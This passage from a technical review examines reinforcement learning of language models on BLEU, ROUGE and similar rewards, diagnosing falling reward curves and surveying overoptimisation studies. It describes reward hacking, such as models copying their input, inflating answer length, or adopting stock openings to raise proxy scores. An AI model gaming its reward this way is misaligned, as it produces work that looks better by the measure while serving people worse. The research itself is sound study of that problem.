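The added term is never negative as long as $\eta$ is at most $2/L$, so the objective can only rise or stay level, whether the model is approaching the best optimum or a poor one. A fall in the curve must come from measurement noise, steps that are too large, errors in the estimated gradient, or plotting something other than the objective.

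The model may still settle into a local optimum after the reward falls. A flat stretch in the curve afterwards would be evidence of this, but a plateau in the objective or a loss of exploration would produce the same shape.

### Noise and changing questions

A training curve usually shows the average score of one batch at each step. If the 64 answers in a batch have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{64} = 0.025$. The difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.035, so any two steps have about a one in twenty chance of differing by 0.07 or more even if the model isn't changing. Over 200 steps with an unchanging model, the highest average will typically be about 0.07 above the true mean, and the lower scores after it will look like a decline.

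The noise is larger when several answers share a question. If the batch has eight answers to each of eight questions, and half the variance comes from differences between questions, the standard error is about 0.053. Averaging over 20 steps with new questions at each step reduces it to about 0.012.

The questions can also get harder during a run. If the model averages a reward of 0.6 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones, and the share of easy questions falls from 70 to 30 per cent, the average reward falls from 0.54 to 0.46 even though the model hasn't changed. This can happen when the training file is sorted by source or length, and the same rise and fall then repeats on every pass through the data.

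Scoring every checkpoint on the same held-out questions, with the same sampling settings, removes the effect of changing question difficulty. Comparing two checkpoints question by question removes much of the noise. A held-out set can also reveal overfitting. With only one reference answer per question and several passes over the data, the model may learn the wording of particular references. Similarity to the references would then keep rising on the training questions but fall on new ones.

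### Updates that overshoot

If the step size $\eta$ exceeds $2/L$, a step in the direction of the exact gradient can lower the objective. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and the objective $J(w) = 1 - w^2$, which is highest at $w = 0$. A step of size 1.2 multiplies $w$ by −1.4, so starting from $w = 0.1$, the objective goes from 0.99 to 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.85. It falls even though the model started near the optimum and there is no other optimum.

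PPO's clipping makes such steps less likely but doesn't prevent them. All tokens share the same weights, so updates made for other tokens can push a token's probability past the clipping limit.

Oversized updates tend to cause a sudden drop in reward, along with a jump in the KL divergence between successive versions of the model and a rise in the share of clipped tokens. One test is to resume from a checkpoint before the drop with a lower learning rate. Because the lower rate may only delay the drop, it is better to compare the two runs at the same distance from the starting model than at the same step.

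### Errors in the value model

PPO's advantages depend on the value model's predictions. When $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, a wrong prediction adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the only prediction in the advantage is $V(s_t)$, which is made before the policy samples the token. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes predictions made after the token is sampled, and errors in those can push training in the wrong direction.

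Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a severe case in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length about maths problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. Accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition, fell from the start of training, and the answers became much shorter. The program that checked the answers was unlikely to be biased towards any length, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

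Yuan and colleagues had followed the common practice of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give lower scores to unfinished ones, so the copy's predictions rose as an answer went on, whether or not the answer was good. If they rise by 0.01 per token and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage estimate is too high by about $0.01/(1-0.95) = 0.2$ for every token far from the end, but by almost nothing for tokens near the end. According to Yuan and colleagues, this made the policy favour early tokens and shorten its answers.

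The value model also learned poorly during training. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward's direct contribution to an earlier token's training target is scaled by $0.95^{k}$, where $k$ is the number of tokens between them. At 100 tokens, this factor is 0.6 per cent.

Their remedy has two parts. Before PPO starts, they train the value model on answers from a frozen model until its predictions are accurate. During PPO, they set $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets but keep it below 1 for the advantages to reduce noise. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME was 5.6 per cent with ordinary PPO, 29.4 per cent with only the first part, and 41.9 per cent with both. GRPO, which has no value model, reached 35.8 per cent. The paper's introduction gives a larger gain, from 5.6 to 49.0 per cent, but the 49.0 comes from runs with twice the length limit. *VAPO* (2025), a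 later method for reasoning tasks, describes the same failure and adopts both parts.

These runs show that PPO can lower accuracy even when the reward measures correctness. They apply only partly to similarity scores. BLEU and ROUGE have no reward model from which to initialise the value model, so the first error can't arise in the same form. The value model of Ramamurthy and colleagues instead has a randomly initialised final layer, so its first predictions are arbitrary. The second error can affect even short answers. In a sixty-token answer, the first token's target receives only about 5 per cent of the final score directly. The rest has to pass back through the value model's predictions over many updates.

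Shorter answers would also lower some similarity scores. If the reference answer has 60 words and the output shrinks from 60 words to 40, BLEU's brevity penalty falls from 1 to 0.61, so the score drops by 39 per cent even if the phrases match as well as before.

One useful check on the value model is explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for. Another is the average advantage at each position in the answer, which should be close to zero. If the value model and the language model share a network, early updates to the value model can damage the language model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports higher rewards with separate networks, which prevent this damage.

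### Truncated answers

Training programs limit the length of each answer. If the model's answers grow towards that limit, more of them are cut off and lose the reward for whatever the missing text would have matched in the reference. Suppose complete answers have an average reward of 0.6 and truncated ones 0.2. If the share of truncated answers rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the overall average falls from 0.58 to 0.48.

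Sampling again from the same checkpoint with a higher length limit tests this without further training. Looking only at the complete answers is less reliable, because they may come mostly from questions that are easy to answer briefly.

### What the plot includes

The plotted "reward" may be the similarity score after the KL penalty. Suppose similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while the KL divergence from the starting model rises from 5 to 12. With a coefficient of 0.02, the plotted value goes from

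$$0.50 - 0.02 \times 5 = 0.40 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.56 - 0.02 \times 12 = 0.32$$

The answers have moved closer to the references, but the curve has fallen by a fifth. With any coefficient above about 0.009, the plotted value would fall despite this rise in similarity.

PPO maximises the penalised reward, so if the KL coefficient is constant, a fall in that reward still needs an explanation, such as oversized updates. But some programs change the coefficient during training, as Ramamurthy and colleagues did. If it doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 while similarity stays at 0.50 and KL at 5, the penalised reward drops from 0.40 to 0.30 although the model hasn't changed.

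Normalised rewards can mislead in a similar way. Some programs subtract the running mean of past scores from each new score and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose the raw score climbs steadily from 0.40 to 0.50 in the first 100 steps and then stays there, and the standard deviation is 0.2. The running mean is 0.45 at step 100 and 0.495 at step 1,000, so the normalised reward falls from 0.25 to about 0.03 even though the raw score stays at 0.50.

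### When similarity rises and quality falls

During overoptimisation, the proxy reward usually keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls. Whether the similarity curve rises or falls is therefore poor evidence of whether overoptimisation is happening.

Stiennon and colleagues found this pattern with ROUGE in 2020, using best-of-N sampling rather than PPO. They took a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with SFT to summarise Reddit posts, sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a post, and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. The selected score rises with the number of samples, but people's preference for the selected summaries over the reference summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when a learned reward model made the selection.

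ROUGE also became less informative as summaries improved. Its rankings matched people's choices in about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from SFT models. For summaries from a model trained with PPO on human preferences, the figure was about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

One reason is that the reference summaries weren't the best summaries. People preferred the smaller PPO-trained model's summaries to the references 61 per cent of the time. On news articles, they gave the references an average of 5.54 on a seven-point scale, and gave 6.23 to summaries that copied the article's first three sentences. The researchers examined 20 cases in which people strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. A model that reproduced such references perfectly would get the highest possible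 similarity score, but its summaries would still be worse than the copied sentences.

We can be less certain how far the ROUGE result applies to PPO. In the same study, best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average reward, but the PPO runs used learned reward models rather than ROUGE. Those runs also showed overoptimisation. A little training against an early reward model improved the summaries, but much more training made them worse, until people tended to prefer the summaries with lower rewards.

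### Gao's formula

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the turning point more precisely by using a model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, then used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of three million to three billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a language model of 1.2 billion parameters on the proxy models' scores, with no KL penalty in most runs. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

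With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The slope is $a - b\log d - b$. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

$$d = \exp\!\Big(\frac{a}{b} - 1\Big)$$

and the gain there is $b$ times this distance. For $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = e \approx 2.72$, which is a KL of about 7.4, and the gain is about 1.36. The gain is back to zero at a KL of about 55, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

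The position of the peak is very sensitive to $b$. Halving $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak to a KL of about 403. In Gao and colleagues' runs, $a$ was nearly the same across proxy sizes and $b$ was smaller for larger proxies, so a larger proxy allowed more training before quality fell. They note that the formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A plot of the gold score against the number of steps therefore has much the same shape as a plot against $d$. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

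Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality after its initial rise mainly to training that moves the model towards kinds of answers on which the proxy is no longer reliable. Noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, choosing answers that the proxy rates one point higher raises true quality by half a point on average. This gain is smaller than the gain in the proxy, but quality never falls.

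One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidate answers, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the larger "gold" model. With 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. With 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, so these curves show divergence from that model and only indirectly from human judgement.

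None of the proxies was a similarity score, and there is reason to expect a different curve with one. Learned reward models can keep giving high scores to increasingly strange text, but a similarity score is highest for the reference answer itself. In the earlier drug example, the share of right answers was below its starting level at a KL of about 0.5 and above it at about 1.7. Gao's formula does not produce this kind of recovery, though a recovery is also unlikely when the reference answers are long.

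### What later work adds

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this effect in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-N sampling could reach. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

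That is very slow growth, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40 per cent across a 500-fold increase in data. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest proxy $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, with no PPO training. A similarity score isn't trained on comparisons, so the nearest equivalent of more data would be more or better reference answers, which these results don't cover.

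The rise and fall is not specific to PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula also fits the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a recent example with PPO in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on a learned reward. Every tenth of a pass through the data, another language model compared its answers with those of the SFT model it started from. The win rate fell once the proxy reward passed about 6, even though the reward kept rising. After one pass, the trained model won only 0.4 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, and its answers were more than twice as long.

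They also saw the value model's loss become less stable, and suggest that very high rewards are hard for it to predict. If so, overoptimisation and value-model error can make each other worse in the same run.

Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{base}})}}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the score of an answer sampled from the starting model. The paper calls this the "reference reward", but it involves no stored reference answer. The new reward changes fastest when the model is about as good as it was at the start, and can't exceed 1 however high $r$ goes. By default the method averages over ten such samples, though one worked about as well. With PAR, the model won 75.4 per cent of the AlpacaEval comparisons, and its win rate held up through a second pass.

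PAR probably helps less with BLEU or ROUGE, which already lie between 0 and 1. It also doesn't change how the answers rank. In the drug example, with $r_{\text{base}} = 0.49$, PAR changes the reward for the wrong near-copy from 0.80 (its ROUGE-L score) to 0.58, and the reward for the correct paraphrase from 0.36 to 0.47. The gap is smaller, but training still favours the wrong answer.

In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, by contrast, the win rate and the proxy reward fell together late in training. They take this as a sign that GRPO avoids reward hacking, because the reward still tracked quality. But a model that gets worse even by its own reward has some other problem, such as oversized updates or noisy advantages from groups of only five answers. The paper doesn't identify the cause.

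### Curves from runs with reference answers

The published evidence is weaker for rewards based on reference answers. The learning curves that open Ramamurthy and colleagues' paper are from the film-review task, where a sentiment classifier supplies the reward and no reference answers are involved. Without a KL penalty, PPO easily reached a high reward, but perplexity rose, meaning the text became less predictable to an ordinary language model. These curves show that text can become less fluent while the reward rises.

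Razin and colleagues reported PPO results on overlap scores, which involve references, but a starting average and a final average can't show whether the scores peaked in between. The slight drop in ROUGE-L on NarrativeQA is consistent with a slow decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a flat curve with some noise.

Stiennon and colleagues' curve for ROUGE shows human preference peaking as the number of candidates grows, not over training steps. It supports the expectation that PPO on ROUGE would eventually make summaries worse, but gives no reason to expect the ROUGE curve itself to fall. The published training curves for PrefBERT, a small network that scores answers against a reference, come from GRPO, which has no value model, so they can't show value-model errors.

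### What to log

A reward curve alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart, so it helps to record the raw similarity score on a fixed set of held-out questions, the KL divergence and its coefficient, answer lengths, the share of clipped tokens, the value model's explained variance, and the spread of scores for each question. Detecting overoptimisation also requires an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings of a small sample.

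| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Batch averages fall, but the score on fixed questions is steady | Noise or harder questions | Average over more steps; shuffle the data |
| Similarity rises on training questions and falls on held-out ones | Overfitting to the references' wording | Make fewer passes over the data |
| The score drops suddenly as KL between updates and clipping jump | Oversized updates | Resume from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate |
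| Answers shorten and advantages depend on token position | Value-model error | Train the value model first; use $\lambda = 1$ for its targets |
| More answers reach the length limit | Truncation | Rescore the same checkpoint with a higher limit |
| The penalised reward falls while similarity rises | Growing KL or a changed coefficient | Plot similarity, KL and the coefficient separately |
| The normalised reward falls while the raw score is steady | The running mean is catching up | Plot the raw score |
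| Similarity rises while independent quality falls | Overoptimisation | Return to the checkpoint with the best independent score |
| Similarity and independent quality fall together | Unstable training | Check update sizes, the value model and truncation |
| The score is flat and answers to each question score alike | Plateau or lost exploration | Draw more samples; add a short SFT phase |
| The score is flat although answers to each question score differently | KL limit, noisy gradients or possibly a local optimum | Weaken the penalty; use larger batches; restart from another checkpoint |

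## Results from models trained on similarity scores

Training a model on a similarity score usually raises the score, but the effect on the answers is much less predictable. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher found that training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE but made the summaries less readable. Later results vary between severe damage and gains that nearly match those from a learned reward model.

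### PPO on seven tasks

The 2022 study by Ramamurthy and colleagues is still the closest thing to a large test of PPO on reference answers. They used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to continue film reviews and T5-base (220 million) for the six GRUE tasks that have reference texts. On each task they trained separate models on different rewards. For CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence from given words, they used six, including ROUGE-L, METEOR and two versions of BLEU. They graded every model on a mix of measures, so that a model that had learned to exploit one score would probably do badly on others.

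Ramamurthy and colleagues compared SFT, PPO, and SFT followed by PPO. They also tested their own variant of PPO, natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), which limits the tokens the model can sample during training. PPO was designed for far fewer choices than the 32,000 or 50,000 tokens in these vocabularies, and they suspected that the number of choices made training unstable. NLPO keeps a second copy of the model, refreshes it every few updates, and allows only the smallest set of next tokens to which this copy gives a combined probability of 90 per cent. As a result, training can't reinforce a correct word outside that set.

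According to the paper's summary table, reinforcement learning without SFT beat SFT on only two tasks, film reviews and conversation, and human raters agreed on both. The paper's text also describes summarisation as a success. SFT was clearly better on CommonGen and on ToTTo, where the model describes a table. On automatic measures, SFT followed by PPO usually beat either method alone.

People were less impressed by SFT followed by PPO. Three raters per answer scored quality and fluency on five of the tasks, and on two of these they rated SFT alone higher. Overall, SFT followed by NLPO came first, then SFT alone, then SFT followed by PPO. PPO without SFT came last among the trained models. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that some models may have exploited the rewards in ways that the automatic measures didn't detect. Combining these measures gives less protection against this than it seems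 to, because most of them compare the output with the same references.

On CommonGen and ToTTo, models trained with PPO but without SFT learned another exploit that was easy to see, repeating parts of their input. Copying probably raised the reward because the given words and the contents of the table also appear in the references. Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute the repetition to the KL penalty, which kept the model close to a starting model that couldn't do the task. Repetition was less of a problem when they ran SFT first and measured the penalty relative to the resulting model.

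They also compared METEOR with a reward learned from human choices. People judged 417 pairs of CommonGen sentences, and an 11-billion-parameter model learned to predict their choices. In a new comparison, people preferred the model trained on this reward in 682 cases (54 per cent) and the model trained on METEOR in 587, a small advantage for the learned reward.

### ROUGE-L and BERTScore on tuned models

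More recent studies use GRPO and larger models. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

The training set had about 29,500 questions from three sources. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Alpaca contains instructions answered by an older OpenAI model. LongForm pairs passages from Wikipedia and other web pages with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. The reference answers average 185 words.

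Li and colleagues tested four rewards: ROUGE-L, BERTScore, their own scorer PrefBERT, and a learned reward model with three billion parameters that does not use the reference answer. PrefBERT is a network of 150 million parameters that takes the reference answer and the model's answer and predicts a human-style rating from 1 to 5. They trained it on 19,000 rated answers. GPT-4 rated all the trained models from 1 to 5, and people also rated the 3B ones.

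| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4's rating | 3B, GPT-4's rating | 3B, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Reward model without references | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| SFT on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

Training on either similarity score made the 1.5B model much worse. The share of its answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 39 per cent to 9 per cent with ROUGE-L and 7 per cent with BERTScore. The 3B model changed much less; after training, GPT-4 rated it slightly lower and people rated it slightly higher. The human ratings cover only 150 questions, and all four raters were authors on the paper. If individual ratings vary by about a point, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.12, so the increases of 0.10 and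 0.02 in the human ratings may be noise.

PrefBERT improved both models in GPT-4's ratings, but its advantage over ROUGE-L is less clear in the human results. The raters also ranked the answers of seven models, and a statistical model converted the rankings into shares of wins that sum to 100 per cent. PrefBERT's share was 17.4 per cent, compared with 17.1 for ROUGE-L and 12.6 for the untrained 3B model. PrefBERT's published average human rating, 3.36, is lower than its ratings on all three datasets (3.5, 3.55 and 3.6), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the dataset figures are correct, PrefBERT's advantage is larger than the table shows.

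### Little change in reward

In the 3B runs, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 over training, and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. Li and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak and left the models' answers vague. When they asked these models to categorise three AI technologies, the models gave a generic definition of each instead. The share of word pairs occurring more than once in the ROUGE-L model's output also rose, from 4.7 per cent before training to 8.6 per cent after.

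A weak signal might explain why the 3B model hardly improved, but not why the 1.5B model got so much worse, since a model that learns nothing should stay about where it started. GRPO enlarges even tiny differences between scores, so the 1.5B model may have received large updates based on differences in wording that had little to do with quality. This is a guess, because the paper reports no reward curves for that model.

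The reward model that ignored the references, by contrast, gave longer answers higher rewards, and by step 60 the 3B model was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 before training. GPT-4 rated it highest of the trained models, but people rated it well below the untrained one. The long answers also added about ten hours to training.

PrefBERT's answers averaged 258 words, and 81 per cent of them used Markdown formatting such as headings and lists, up from 29 per cent. The raters often noted that structured answers were easier to read. The study doesn't separate the effects of layout and content.

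### BLEU on base models

*BLEUBERI* reports much better results. It used GRPO to train base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, on 5,000 questions with one reference each. The questions came from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data. In the pool from which the researchers chose them, people had written about 45 per cent of the references and language models had written the rest. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks of open-ended questions, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

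| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass over the questions | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Llama had probably seen little instruction data in pretraining, so the researchers first ran SFT on 50,000 examples. Llama's first row shows its score after SFT.

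The random reward is an important control because other researchers had found that random rewards improved some Qwen models at maths, and Choshen and colleagues had found that a constant reward improved translation as much as BLEU did. Here, a random number between 0 and 1 raised the 7B model's average by one point and lowered the 3B model's by more than four. The 7B model's ten-point gain must therefore depend on the information in the BLEU scores.

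With an equal number of steps, SFT beat the BLEU reward by about one point on the 7B model and four on the 3B model, and matched it on Llama. GRPO also has to generate eight answers per question, so each step takes more compute. On these benchmarks, rewarding overlap with a reference answer had no clear advantage over training on the reference directly.

Other tests were more favourable to BLEU. The researchers used VeriScore, which extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them against web search results, but doesn't measure whether the answer addresses the question. On two sets of questions, the BLEU-trained 7B model did better than both the SFT model and the model trained with a learned reward model. On a third, it did about as well as the reward-model-trained one. On creative tasks, where a single reference might seem most restrictive, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7, compared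 with 67.2 for the reward-model-trained one and 51.3 before training.

Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each. The first judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-model-trained one in 67.5 per cent of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5 per cent. Ties count in BLEU's favour, so the second co-author strictly preferred the reward-model-trained model in the remaining 47.5 per cent. The two methods look roughly equal to human readers, but this test didn't include the untrained model or SFT.

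### Which questions to train on

For the main runs, the researchers had the base model answer 50,000 questions and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. To measure the effect of this choice, they trained the 7B model on sets of 1,000 questions. The average score was 45.3 with the hardest questions, 38.8 with medium ones, 33.4 with the easiest and 40.7 with a random set.

With the easiest questions, the model ended slightly below its starting score of 34.3. When its answers already overlap heavily with the references, the remaining differences in BLEU may come mostly from word choice. The learned reward model was less sensitive to the choice of questions, giving almost the same result on 5,000 chosen by BLEU as on 5,000 chosen by its own scores.

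In the older PPO studies, Razin and colleagues and Ramamurthy and colleagues found that models often needed SFT before reinforcement learning. *BLEUBERI* found that the Qwen models did worse with SFT followed by GRPO than with GRPO alone. These models may have seen enough instructions during pretraining to attempt most tasks, which would have left them less to learn from SFT.

### One reference or several

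The researchers then kept the model and the number of questions fixed and changed the references.

| Source of the references | Average for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

With several references, BLEU counts a phrase if it occurs in any of them, and bases the brevity penalty on the one closest in length. This gives right answers more chances to match, but also wrong answers, which can combine phrases from different references. The five sources were Tulu 3, o4-mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. Adding the other four to Tulu 3 did not improve on Tulu 3 alone, though the gap of 1.1 points could be noise if each figure comes from a single run. The five-reference model still beat every model trained on only one of the other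 four sources.

The strength of the model that wrote the references mattered surprisingly little. References from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, worked nearly as well as Claude's. The exception was Gemini, whose references raised the score on WildBench, a set of real user questions, from 51.8 to 61.8, but lowered it on the first version of ArenaHard, a set of difficult questions, from 16.2 to 10.1.

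Length is the likely reason. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and Claude's 300, while the model being trained could write at most 512. Even an answer at the limit would have a brevity penalty of about $e^{1-670/512} \approx 0.73$, so the model could nearly always raise its reward by writing more. The researchers had found that long references made BLEU agree less with people's judgments, but they didn't shorten Gemini's references and train again.

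The exact formula also mattered less than one might expect. With five references, training on BERTScore gave an average of 44.2, and training on a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L gave 41.6. Adding a learned reward model to BLEU gave 43.9, lower than BLEU alone, although the combination had matched people's judgments better.

### "Certainly!"

After training on BLEU, the 3B Qwen model began 52 per cent of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 7B model 27 per cent. This opening was rare before training. Copying the references can't explain the change, because fewer than 1 per cent of them contain the word. After training with the learned reward model, the same two models began 71 and 35 per cent of their answers with "Sure!". Neither opening became common in Llama's answers.

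*BLEUBERI* suggests that GRPO amplifies slight tendencies left over from Qwen's pretraining. That would explain why Llama differs, but the reward must matter too, since both sizes of Qwen adopted one word with BLEU and another with the reward model. "Certainly!" may make the model more likely to continue like a helpful assistant, and such answers may overlap more with the references. One unmatched word barely lowers the BLEU score of a 200-word answer, so the opening would become more likely even though it matches nothing in the references. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would only require forcing the model to start with or without the word and comparing the scores.

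### Why the two studies disagree

Training on BERTScore made a model worse in one study and better in the other, so the choice of score can't fully explain why the results disagree. The studies also differ in their starting models, references, questions, length of training and judges.

The starting model is probably the most important difference. *BLEUBERI* gives an example where the 7B base model, asked for four headlines about bio-energy, produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it. Such a model can improve by training on almost any reference answer. Training with the BLEU reward raised the base model's average score to 44.6, while the developer's tuned version scored 51.2. A model that starts at the tuned level can gain less from the same references and has more existing ability to lose. This explanation is a conjecture, because neither study trained the base and tuned versions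 of one model on the same data.

The SFT results support it indirectly. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, SFT on the references lowered GPT-4's ratings of the 1.5B model by 0.64 points, while ROUGE-L and BERTScore rewards lowered them by 0.59 and 0.74. In *BLEUBERI*, SFT raised the 7B model's benchmark score by 11.5 points, and the BLEU reward raised it by 10.3 in the same number of steps. If imitating the references makes a model worse, rewarding it for resembling them probably will too.

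Poor references may account for much of the damage to the 1.5B model. ELI5's references are casual Reddit posts, and Li and colleagues say many may be low in quality or wrong. The 1.5B model lost 1.27 points with BERTScore and 1.43 with SFT on ELI5, but only 0.39 and 0.11 on Alpaca. However, when the reward was a similarity score, the 3B model lost about as much on Alpaca as on ELI5. PrefBERT also improved both models on ELI5 with the same references. It was trained on human ratings, so it may reward clear, complete answers even when the reference is unclear and incomplete.

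*BLEUBERI* tested reference sources and question selection on at least one model. Both had large effects, but training on a random set of questions still gave a gain of more than six points, so selection alone can't turn its gain into a loss. Training on the easiest questions gave no gain. A tuned model may likewise gain little from most questions, because it already answers them competently.

The amount of training differed too. Li and colleagues trained on roughly 118,000 answers, four to each of about 29,500 questions. The main runs in *BLEUBERI* used 40,000 answers, and the runs on 1,000 questions used only 8,000. More training allows more overoptimisation, but neither study reports quality at several points in a run, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

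The choice of judge can determine whether a small effect looks positive or negative, as it did for the 3B model. It can also reverse a large effect when answers are very long. GPT-4's preference for length might explain part of its lower ratings for the models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, whose answers were slightly shorter after training. It is unlikely to explain why the 1.5B model's share of good answers fell by more than three quarters. People never rated that model, so the only evidence for the worst result in either study is GPT-4's ratings.

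### Translation and summarisation in 2026

Translation remains the most favourable use of similarity rewards. Dong and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to transcribe English speech and then translate it into Arabic, Chinese, German or Japanese. The reward combined chrF++ against one reference translation with the accuracy of the transcript. Compared with SFT on the same data, GRPO raised average BLEU from 32.60 to 33.42 on the main test set and from 28.62 to 29.29 on FLEURS, a separate dataset that they didn't use for training. The FLEURS gain suggests that the model didn't just learn to imitate one set of references. But all the measures are automatic, and BLEU and chrF++ share many weaknesses.

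A model may never sample the reference answer, so Dong and colleagues added it to each group of four sampled answers, which let training reinforce it directly. On the validation data, BLEU rose by 1.27 points on the collection used for training and fell by 1.27 on FLEURS. The reward, chrF++, fell on both. Adding the reference may have tied the model more closely to the training collection's wording, but single runs can't establish that.

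They also found that training the model to translate directly, with a reward that covered only the translation, made it worse at transcription. Its word error rate in a separate transcription test rose from 7.71 to 8.71 per cent, and from 6.87 to 8.13 per cent on FLEURS. Including transcription in both the answer and the reward prevented this.

By contrast, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used GRPO with a reward computed without reference answers, by two neural networks that compare a translation with the source sentence. On Yoruba, SFT on reference translations raised chrF++ by 1.56 points but lowered COMET-22, a learned measure of translation quality, by 0.022. GRPO raised chrF++ by only 0.97 points but also raised COMET-22 by 0.004. The COMET-22 comparison slightly favours GRPO, because one of its two reward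 networks comes from the same family as COMET-22. Even so, SFT brought the translations closer to the references while lowering their measured quality. On Arabic, where the starting model was already strong, SFT was clearly better, raising chrF++ by 1.27 points compared with 0.10 for GRPO.

*LexLattice* (Rittikar and Ramanna, 2026) used a ROUGE reward to train a summarisation system that selects paragraphs from European Union laws. The system first learned to copy selections that a search procedure had chosen for high ROUGE. It was then trained with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each sampled answer with the average of the others in its group. On English summaries, this second stage changed ROUGE-1 from 54.81 to 54.96, ROUGE-2 from 24.64 to 24.57 and ROUGE-L from 36.04 to 36.57. There was little left to gain because the first stage had already used ROUGE to choose its targets.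 Since the system writes no text of its own, it can't make the errors that make ROUGE risky elsewhere, such as changing "lowers" to "raises", but it can still select the wrong paragraphs.

### From GRPO to PPO

Of these studies, only the one by Ramamurthy and colleagues used PPO. *BLEUBERI* cites earlier work in which GRPO did as well as PPO with a learned reward model, but that work doesn't show that the two perform equally well with BLEU or ROUGE-L as the reward.

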